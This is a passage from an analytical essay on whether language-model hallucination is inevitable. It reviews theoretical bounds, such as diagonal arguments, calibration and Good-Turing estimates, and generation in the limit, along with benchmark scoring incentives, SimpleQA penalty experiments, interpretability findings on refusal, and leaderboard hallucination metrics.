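The diagonal limit is very weak in this version, which allows for models that choose their answers at random. It guarantees that the model's most probable answer is wrong, but that answer's probability is only guaranteed to be at least 1/N, where N is the number of possible answers. With a thousand possible answers, that minimum is 0.1%. The information limit has the most practical relevance, since a finite model can't store every detail of every book. But a model that lacks a passage can decline to quote it. Shi and colleagues count it as a failure when a model refuses to answer whether code will stop, much as Xu and colleagues' definition does when read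 literally.

They also describe two "escape routes". One is to connect the model to an oracle, a source that always supplies the correct answer. They use this to model retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, and they prove that a model that repeats the oracle's answers never hallucinates. This is true by definition because the oracle is always correct, but a real document collection can be wrong or incomplete.

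In their experiment, they gave a small model, Mistral-7B, access to a collection of invented scientific facts, and it answered about 98.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. When they corrupted 15% of the data, its score fell to 76.5%. Retrieval helped a great deal, but it depended on the quality of the documents, and the model still made some errors when they were clean.

The other workaround is continual learning, in which developers keep updating the model with new information. This can relax the information limit, but it doesn't affect the diagonal argument, which already covers every stage of training. In the experiment, updating the model without retrieval gave about 81% accuracy and made it worse at general knowledge questions. Combining updates with retrieval gave about 96.5% accuracy, and 92.3% with the corrupted data.

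Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, uses ideas from economics. He models the parts of an LLM, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auction who compete to influence the answer. Ideally, four conditions would hold:

- Each part reports its knowledge truthfully.
- The parts' contributions balance, so that the answer has no more confidence behind it than they supply.
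- Every part with relevant knowledge takes part.
- The result is the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that these conditions cannot all hold when the parts compete over a fact they all have. He illustrates the trade-off with a model that has information that two countries were negotiating but none about the outcome. It could invent a trade agreement, which would be satisfying but false. It could also report the talks and state that it has no information about how they ended. This second answer contains no false statement, but he counts it as a compromise because users may find it unsatisfying.

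Karpowicz proves that, under his conditions, a mismatch between the confidence of the answer and that of the model's parts is unavoidable. This mismatch can occur even when the answer is true, and despite the paper's title, he writes that his result is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". In his version for transformers, the size of the mismatch depends on how one divides the model into parts, although the output stays the same, so it can't measure how often the model is wrong.

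He also shows that under certain conditions a program can check whether an answer follows from a given body of evidence, though not whether the evidence is true. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues study whether a program can learn to detect hallucinations. According to Karpowicz, they prove that it cannot if it sees only correct examples, but that it can if experts also supply labelled errors. As with Xu and colleagues' Theorem 3, the impossibility depends on restricting the information the system receives.

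### Which kind of inevitability the proof supports

Of the four readings of "inevitable", the diagonal argument comes closest to proving (a), that every model errs on some possible question, but it shows only that every model errs in some possible world. Turing's argument proves (a) for models that must answer yes or no, because it produces a real question that the model gets wrong. For models that may abstain, (a) must be weakened to say that every model leaves some questions unanswered or gets them wrong.

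The proof does not support (b), that base models err at a positive rate on certain facts, because it contains no rates. That claim rests on Kalai and Vempala's separate statistical argument. The proof also does not support (c), that deployed systems will always err often enough to matter. Suzuki and colleagues' theorem shows that errors on infinitely many inputs can be too rare to notice, and most deployed agents have tools that put them outside the scope of Theorem 3. Computability theory does not support (d), that nobody can make models abstain when they are unsure, because Imamura's result limits only which questions a system can answer without error.

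Cossio takes the theorem to mean that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination rather than eliminate it. That is a sensible goal, but the theorem doesn't show how far they can reduce it.

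## Why prediction produces false statements about rare facts

Kalai and Vempala's statistical argument concerns base models and facts that nobody could work out from other facts. Unlike the diagonal argument, it gives an error rate and doesn't need a world built to contradict the model.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a place called Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well. But if a program uses the same good predictions to write whole sentences about who ate what, where and when, most of those sentences will be false.

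### Calibration for whole statements

Calibration is a fairly low standard. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to statements rather than tokens, so two wordings of the same fact count as one statement. They group together all the statements to which a model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability matches the group's share of new text from the source of the training data. A model that has no information about a stranger's birthday can meet this standard by giving all 365 dates the same probability.

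Kalai and Vempala argue that modern models hallucinate more than older ones because they write plausible statements. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word, but they mostly produced gibberish that nobody would mistake for fact.

### Estimating what the training data missed

How much probability should a calibrated model give to facts that its training data did not contain? The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, answers this with a simple count. Suppose the training data consists of ten documents, each of which gives one person's birthday:

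| Person | Documents that give the birthday |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 4 |
| Marie Curie | 3 |
| Ann | 1 |
| Bob | 1 |
| Carla | 1 |

Three of the ten documents contain a one-off fact, meaning one that appears exactly once in the training data. The next document from the same source therefore has an estimated 30% chance of giving a birthday that is not in the table.

To see why, we can remove one of the ten documents at random and treat it as new. It contains something missing from the other nine only if it is Ann's, Bob's or Carla's, which has a three in ten chance. Three of the five people (60%) appear only once, but the estimate is 30% because it counts documents, and Einstein and Curie each appear in more than one. An estimate from ten documents is very rough, but the method becomes accurate with large amounts of data.

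A calibrated model trained on these documents should assign about 30% of its probability to birthdays that don't appear in them. The documents don't show which of those birthdays are right, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. So nearly 30% of the birthdays the model produces will be false, even though every document was true.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

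### The bound and a test of it

In its simplest form, Kalai and Vempala's result is that, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration is the mismatch, from 0 to 1, between the model's probabilities and the source's. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.7 percentage points. The third term is tiny for subjects such as lunches, where false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones. But a birthday has only 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. That makes this version of the bound almost useless for birthdays, a problem fixed in a later version.

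The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all the facts are true, that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, and that the model writes without a prompt. Real training data contains errors and goes out of date, which should make hallucination more common. The proof also makes a more restrictive assumption, that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is roughly right for statements about what someone ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic. A model can learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523 without having seen that inequality, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to get such inequalities wrong.

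They also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. In the birthday example, a program could recite a fact from the training data 70% of the time and pick an unseen statement at random the other 30%. It would be close to calibrated, and its hallucination rate would be no higher than the one-off share.

The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain one-off facts, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as reference lists and their authors' web pages, so the bound gives no reason to expect invented references. Models have still been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

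Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item only from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the share of one-off facts from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the share of one-off facts because miscalibration rose too.

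The researchers then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5% of the examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. In tests on language models, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The experiments support the direction of both effects, but their size varied a lot between models and datasets, so the formula can't reliably predict a particular product's error rate.

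### Every model is also a classifier

Kalai and colleagues generalised the argument in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. They start by noting that anyone can use a language model to sort true statements from false ones, by checking whether the model gives each statement a high enough probability. If this test sorts statements badly, the model must also generate errors.

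Their theorem uses these quantities:

- **V** is the set of valid statements and **E** the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- **p(x)** is the probability of statement x in the source of the training data. It is zero for every error, because they assume error-free data.
- **p̂(x)** is the probability that the model generates x.
- **err** is the model's error rate, the total probability it gives to statements in E.
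- **err_iiv** is its error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The model counts as accepting x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|.
- **δ** is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the source gives to them.

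For every model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The error appears on the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model's probability is at least twice as large, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

The model gives each valid statement it rejects a probability of at most 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. There are |V| valid statements, so the rejected ones together get at most |V|/|E|. A calibrated model gives all the statements it rejects, valid or not, the same total probability as the source does, so the rest of that total must go to errors.

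Suppose a source mentions 100 people equally often, but the training data includes the birthdays of only 80. With 365 possible birthdays per person, there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. The model gives a probability of 1% to each of the 80 birthdays it has seen and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people. Each of those statements gets a probability of 1 in 36,500, just below the threshold of 1 in 36,400.

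The classifier therefore accepts the 80 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including 20 true statements. It is wrong about a fifth of the valid half of the test and none of the other half, so err_iiv is 10%. The model and the source both give 80% to the accepted statements, so δ is zero:

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, so the bound is very close in this case.

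A further theorem covers models that are asked questions and may answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact formula subtracts some corrections from that 20%. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18.9% with a billion training examples, but only 7.7% with a million.

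Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. A calibrated model will learn to give that response about as often as it appears in the text, but it will still produce dates for the remaining questions, including those whose answers were not in the text.

### Spelling, counting and birthdays

The link to classification is useful because researchers already know a lot about why classifiers fail. Kalai and colleagues use the link to explain why base models make some kinds of error much more often than others.

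Base models rarely misspell words. "Greetings" is common in the training text and "Greatings" hardly ever appears, and spelling follows patterns that apply to many words. A good model can tell valid spellings from invalid ones, so err_iiv is low and the bound does not make errors unavoidable.

Counting also follows a rule, but a model may be badly suited to learning it. For example, an old model that sees only the last two words of "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because both sentences end in "out of". If they are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category, because models receive words as tokens rather than individual letters. A better model can avoid this kind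 of error, as DeepSeek-R1 did by spelling the word out.

Other people's birthdays contain no information about a stranger's birthday, so if the date isn't in the training data, no architecture or amount of computing power can recover it. Models rarely make mistakes about Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries, because these appear many times in the data, but a date that appears in only one obituary is much harder to get right.

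The theorem therefore explains few of the failures on tests of easy problems. A model could usually work out the answers to those questions, and reasoning has greatly improved scores on them, but it can't do the same for questions that depend on facts the model lacks.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The bound is weak if δ is large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small in base models. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the accepted statements by the same factor, then rescale all probabilities so that they still sum to 1. If δ is not zero, a factor slightly above or below 1 would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining adjusts the model to improve those predictions, so it should make such a simple correction and leave δ small.

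GPT-4 provides some evidence for this. OpenAI found that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem uses a somewhat different kind of calibration, which is difficult to measure in a large model.

Post-training has different goals. Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means matching how often statements occur in the source text, rather than the usual sense of estimating how reliable one's answers are. A model that estimates its own uncertainty perfectly, and answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, no longer matches that text, but this doesn't make it a worse assistant.

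In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues respond to people who call hallucination inevitable, including Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. Their counterexample is the program mentioned earlier, which relies on a database and a calculator and otherwise abstains. Since this program makes no errors, the theorem implies that it can't be calibrated. It would be a terrible predictor of ordinary text, but the theorem doesn't rule out a much more useful system that also declines when it lacks an answer. In their earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala warned against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

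### Is giving up calibration enough?

A model can also be miscalibrated without being any more truthful. Here are three ways to handle the 20 people whose birthdays were missing from the training data:

| What the model does about the 20 people | Error rate | δ | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads 20% over all their possible birthdays | 19.9% | 0 | 19.7% |
| Gives 1% to one wrong date for each person | 20% | 20% | none |
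| Never mentions them | 0% | 20% | none |

The last two models are equally miscalibrated, but only one of them avoids errors. In *Innovation*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Das and Srivastava (2026) look for the property that distinguishes these models. They define innovation as giving any nonzero probability to statements outside the training data. If the training data is all true, every false statement is outside it, so a model that hallucinates must innovate.

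They prove that the reverse is also very likely, using Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose at most one in 1,000 unseen statements is true. Any particular unseen statement then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so a model that might produce it has at least a 99.9% chance of being one that hallucinates. There is also at least a 95% chance that false statements receive at least 98% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements. This holds whether the model spreads its guesses widely or concentrates them on a few statements.

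Within this framework, even an uncalibrated model avoids hallucination entirely only if it never innovates. More training data doesn't help if the model keeps innovating at the same rate, although one of Kalai and Vempala's weaker bounds had left open the possibility that it would.

Das and Srivastava's result depends heavily on that assumption about unseen statements. A calculator innovates whenever it adds two numbers that nobody has added before, but its answers are right because arithmetic follows rules. Das and Srivastava describe hallucination as a consequence of innovation without feedback about meaning, and suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. They note that a model given retrieved documents can still make statements that go beyond them, which may be one reason retrieval does not eliminate hallucination.

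Their experiments add little. In one, they trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rates of innovation and hallucination were similar. But the people and language models judging the output assessed only whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption for some of the unseen statements. They point out that the assumption leaves almost no room for scientific discovery, since a discovery is a true statement that was not in the training data. In science, some new ideas are much more plausible than others. A model whose hypotheses each have a 50% chance of being true should make about one false statement per discovery. If the chance is 10%, it should make about nine.

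Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results newer than the models' original training data. Training sets with more one-off facts consistently led to more correct discoveries. The uncertainty that produces hallucinations can therefore also be useful if someone tests the proposals before relying on them.

### The trade-off between validity and breadth

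Researchers have also asked, without using probabilities, whether a program can learn to produce only valid statements from examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe this as a game. An adversary secretly chooses a "language", which here means any infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates that the program knows. The adversary then reveals the strings in that language one by one, in any order. After each one, the program must produce a valid string that has not yet appeared, and it gets no feedback on whether it succeeded.

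Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that a program usually can't work out which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still learn to generate valid strings. For any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, their program eventually stops making mistakes, though it may do so by restricting its output to an ever narrower part of the language.

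For example, suppose the valid set is either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. The program has seen every number from −3 to 10. It can safely answer 11, 12 and so on, which are valid in every case, but −4 is valid only if the set continues below −3. A program that only counts upwards never makes a mistake, but if the set contains all whole numbers, it misses infinitely many of them.

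An adversary can prevent even a cleverer program from eventually covering the whole set without errors. The adversary reveals −3 and higher numbers until the program stops generating anything below −3. If the program never stops, it keeps making errors in the case where the set starts at −3. If it does stop, the adversary reveals −4 and repeats the process. If the program stops every time, the adversary ends up revealing every whole number, and the program has wrongly narrowed its range again and again.

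Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss of breadth was necessary in general. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that it is necessary for most interesting lists of candidates, even when the examples are random rather than chosen by an adversary. For these lists, a program that can produce everything valid must also be able to produce something invalid. The proof applies to any program that generates text one token at a time, including one that uses a code interpreter.

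This definition of breadth is demanding, because a program fails if it misses a single valid string and hallucinates if it gives any probability to an invalid one. The theorem does not show that such errors are frequent. Few users need an assistant that can produce every true statement, and Kalavasis and colleagues note that Kleinberg and Wei later found a method that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial part of the language.

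The impossibility also disappears if the program sees strings labelled as invalid. In the number example, learning that −4 is invalid would be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with these negative examples, a program can learn to achieve both validity and breadth for any list of candidates. They take this as theoretical support for post-training, in which people tell a model which of its answers are bad. In practice, the feedback covers only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and the theorem does not show how much feedback is needed.

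### How far the statistical results support inevitability

The statistical results support reading (b), that base models err at a positive rate on certain facts. The support is strong for facts that nobody can infer, such as strangers' birthdays, as long as the model is close to calibrated. This holds even if the training data has no errors. The trade-off between validity and breadth is closer to reading (a), that every model errs on some possible question, but it applies only to models meant to cover everything valid and trained only on valid examples.

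Reading (c), that deployed systems will always err often enough to matter, needs evidence about those systems. A high one-off share matters little if users rarely ask about such facts or the system looks them up.

The results are evidence against (d), that nobody can make models abstain when they are unsure. A model can avoid inventing birthdays by declining to give those it doesn't know, but it will then predict ordinary text less well. Whether developers train models to do this depends partly on whether their tests reward saying "I don't know" or making a lucky guess.

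## Why trained models guess, and how often they are wrong

On a test that counts only correct answers, a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. A guess such as "September 10" will be correct about once in every 365 tries, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will score higher than one that says it doesn't know, even though nearly all the dates it gives are wrong.

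### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a false answer and an "I don't know" both score zero. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Their proof is that some possible response is correct, so at least one has a nonzero chance of earning a point, while an abstention has none.

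This matters because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release. Suppose two versions have learned exactly the same facts, but one declines to answer when its confidence is low and the other guesses. A developer who picks the version with the higher accuracy score will pick the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests from influential leaderboards, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

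Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but that does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question falsely and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

### Putting a price on errors

The traditional remedy, familiar from some school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model that has probability p of being right will earn on average

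p − (1 − p) × L

if it answers. This is more than zero, and so better than abstaining, when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If t stands for that break-even confidence, the penalty that produces it is

L = t/(1 − t).

To make a model answer only when it is more than 75% sure, for example, a test should set L at 0.75/0.25, or 3. Here is what happens to a model that is 60% sure of its answer:

| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence needed (t) | Average gain from answering at 60% confidence |
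|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With a penalty of 3, the model gains 0.6 × 1 and loses 0.4 × 3, so answering scores 0.6 points less on average than declining.

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model that is 60% sure of its answer scores higher on average by abstaining.

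Penalties of this kind are decades old. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Exam candidates usually know whether they lose marks for wrong answers, but a language model normally doesn't. The same question might come from someone who wants a best guess for a pub quiz or from someone who will act on the answer, and one fixed habit of guessing or declining can't suit both.

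### Two small models compared

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when a particular Mexican politician was vice president. In OpenAI's published results for two of its small models, the older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and the newer GPT-5-mini, with reasoning on, got 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer more than half.

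Kalai and colleagues later reran both models, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction that told the models only correct answers count, so they should always make their best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
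| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy without that instruction therefore came from declining to answer, not from having less knowledge.

GPT-5-mini was usually right to decline. When told to guess, it answered about 62% of the test's questions that it had previously declined, but its share of correct answers rose by only about 6 percentage points. It would therefore have been wrong on roughly nine in ten of the questions it had declined. On a scale where 100 means every answer is right, with a penalty of 1 per error, it would have scored −5 on the plain questions and o4-mini −56, although o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone.

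### An experiment with stated penalties

The main experiment in the *Nature* paper tested whether scoring rules could discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. It used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of late 2025. The method was a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
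3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If they don't, it abstains.

The idea is that a model that has learned a date will usually repeat it, while one that is guessing will tend to give different dates.

The arrows in the table below go from the score without the check to the score with it, out of 100. "Hidden" means the prompt left out how the answers would be marked.

| | Hidden, no penalty (accuracy) | Hidden, penalty of 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty of 1 |
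|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The difference between the first two columns is the share of questions each model got wrong. The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% of the questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. But it also lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

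This contrast overstates the case for stating the scoring rule in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, the check also helped all four models when the scoring was hidden, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The gains of one or two points in that column therefore show only that two attempts are slightly better than one.

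Stating the penalty in the prompt had a separate benefit. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. These models could become more cautious on request, at least to some extent.

The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but they overestimated their chances on the questions they still answered. Kalai and colleagues also stated penalties of 3 and 9, and without the consistency check all four models had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although the prompt made it clear that answering would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong.

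The consistency check raised scores at these penalties too, which suggests that the models' uncertainty was detectable even when it did not stop them from answering. But the check needs three requests instead of one, and it can't catch a false answer that the model gives both times. With the check, Claude Opus 4.5 was still wrong on about 20% of the plain questions, down from about 30% without it.

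### Is scoring really to blame?

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked for OpenAI, blame hallucination on training and scoring rather than on "an inherent LLM deficiency". A company that sells a product with a known fault has an interest in tracing that fault to the way the whole industry scores models, especially when other organisations wrote most of the tests. But the paper also reports an unflattering result for OpenAI's o4-mini, which was wrong on more than three-quarters of the questions. The code and questions are public, so anyone can repeat the work.

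A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't test whether accuracy scores cause hallucination, because it applied different scoring rules to finished models. To test that, researchers would have to train similar models under different rules and compare how often they make things up. The argument that developers respond to leaderboards is plausible, and the proof about abstention is correct, but neither shows how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring and how much from the difficulty of the task.

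Leaderboards don't force developers to build models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, when nearly all the prominent tests rewarded guessing. Customers may influence developers more than tests do. A Live Science headline claimed that OpenAI's remedy would kill ChatGPT, which makes sense only if people would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. A developer who believed that would have a reason to encourage guessing even if leaderboards didn't reward it.

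The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 also complicate the conclusion. If wrong incentives were the whole problem, one might expect a model to behave well once the prompt sets the right ones. Incentives could still be the whole problem, since a sentence in a prompt can't undo months of training under other rules, but then the remedy has to change training as well as testing.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their proposal. People hardly ever tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test that states a penalty for wrong answers is less realistic than one that doesn't. Sorting responses into right, wrong and declined also leaves no place for "I would guess 1846, but I'm not certain", which is often the most useful answer an unsure person can give.

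The statistical bound on rare facts makes some errors inherent in base models, but it doesn't rule out removing them through post-training.

### How a model declines to answer

Researchers at Anthropic have found part of the mechanism that makes a model decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a particular person or the fact that a name is unfamiliar. They then traced how each feature strengthened or weakened others.

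One group of features, active by default when someone asks the assistant a question, leads the model to respond that it can't answer. A familiar name in the question activates other features that suppress this default, and the model answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan, whose name has this effect. The model declines to name the sport of "Michael Batkin" because that made-up name doesn't suppress the default.

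To check that these features caused the behaviour, the researchers switched on the features for a known name or suppressed those for "can't answer". Either change made the model state that Batkin played chess, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

The mechanism also suggests how some hallucinations arise, since a model can recognise a name without having the fact that the question is about. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, but the model had no correct title to offer. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, this explains why a model might confidently give wrong information about a well-known person but refuse to answer questions about an obscure one.

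It also fits a remark in OpenAI's 2025 announcement that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits than for a large one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline all questions in the language, but one with some ability has to assess each question separately, and general familiarity is a poor guide to whether it can answer.

The evidence comes from one small model that is now old, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation. Still, the evidence shows that post-training can make a model decline by default, which counts against reading (d), that nobody can make models abstain when they are unsure. The weak point in this model was the signal that turned the default off.

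### What a hallucination rate measures

The most widely cited figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of factual knowledge, which began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and the models being tested have to answer from memory.

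The test yields three numbers:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **The net score** is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it applies a penalty of 1 per error. It runs from −100 to 100.
- **The hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which include partly correct answers and questions it declined.

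The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than leaving unanswered, among those it doesn't get right. People often mistake it for the share of a model's answers that are false. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a model can answer more questions correctly than other models and still have a very high rate.

GPT-5.5, for example, had the highest accuracy of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in April 2026, at 57%, but its net score was only 20. That means it gave wrong answers to about 37% of the questions. Since it failed to answer 43% correctly, its hallucination rate was 37 out of 43, or about 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 26. The newsletter article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* fairly concluded that GPT-5.5 knew more than its peers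 but was less likely to acknowledge ignorance.

About 39% of the answers GPT-5.5 gave were false (37 out of 94, leaving aside partly correct ones), so the 86% rate is not the share of its answers that were false. A typical user would see a much lower share than even 39%, because the questions are meant to be difficult.

The rate can also get worse when a model improves. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9 has a hallucination rate of 12/21, or 57%. If it learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, even though it makes no more false statements.

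This affects rankings, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For the imaginary model, the new correct answer would add 0.10 points to the index through accuracy and subtract about 0.14 through the hallucination rate. A prominent leaderboard now penalises false answers, as Kalai and colleagues asked, but its penalty can also lower a very accurate model's score for giving another correct answer, a flaw the net score doesn't have.

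### Rates for current models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version of 3,000 questions, after removing many that most models could answer. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, and its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

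Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate comes with fewer correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2, run at different levels of reasoning effort, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon's net score is therefore at most 64, so it answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly. Per hundred questions, then, Claude Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more correct answers than Carbon, but it also gives about 12 false ones, compared with at most about four for Carbon.

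Which of them is better depends on the penalty for each error. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads. With a penalty of 3, it would score 79 − 36 = 43, and Carbon would score higher even if it got only half the questions right.

A low rate is also easy to achieve without much knowledge. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Such a model may be very reliable at declining to answer instead of guessing, but it lacks the knowledge to answer a great many questions.

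The best net score has risen quickly:

| When | Model with the highest net score | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 40 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
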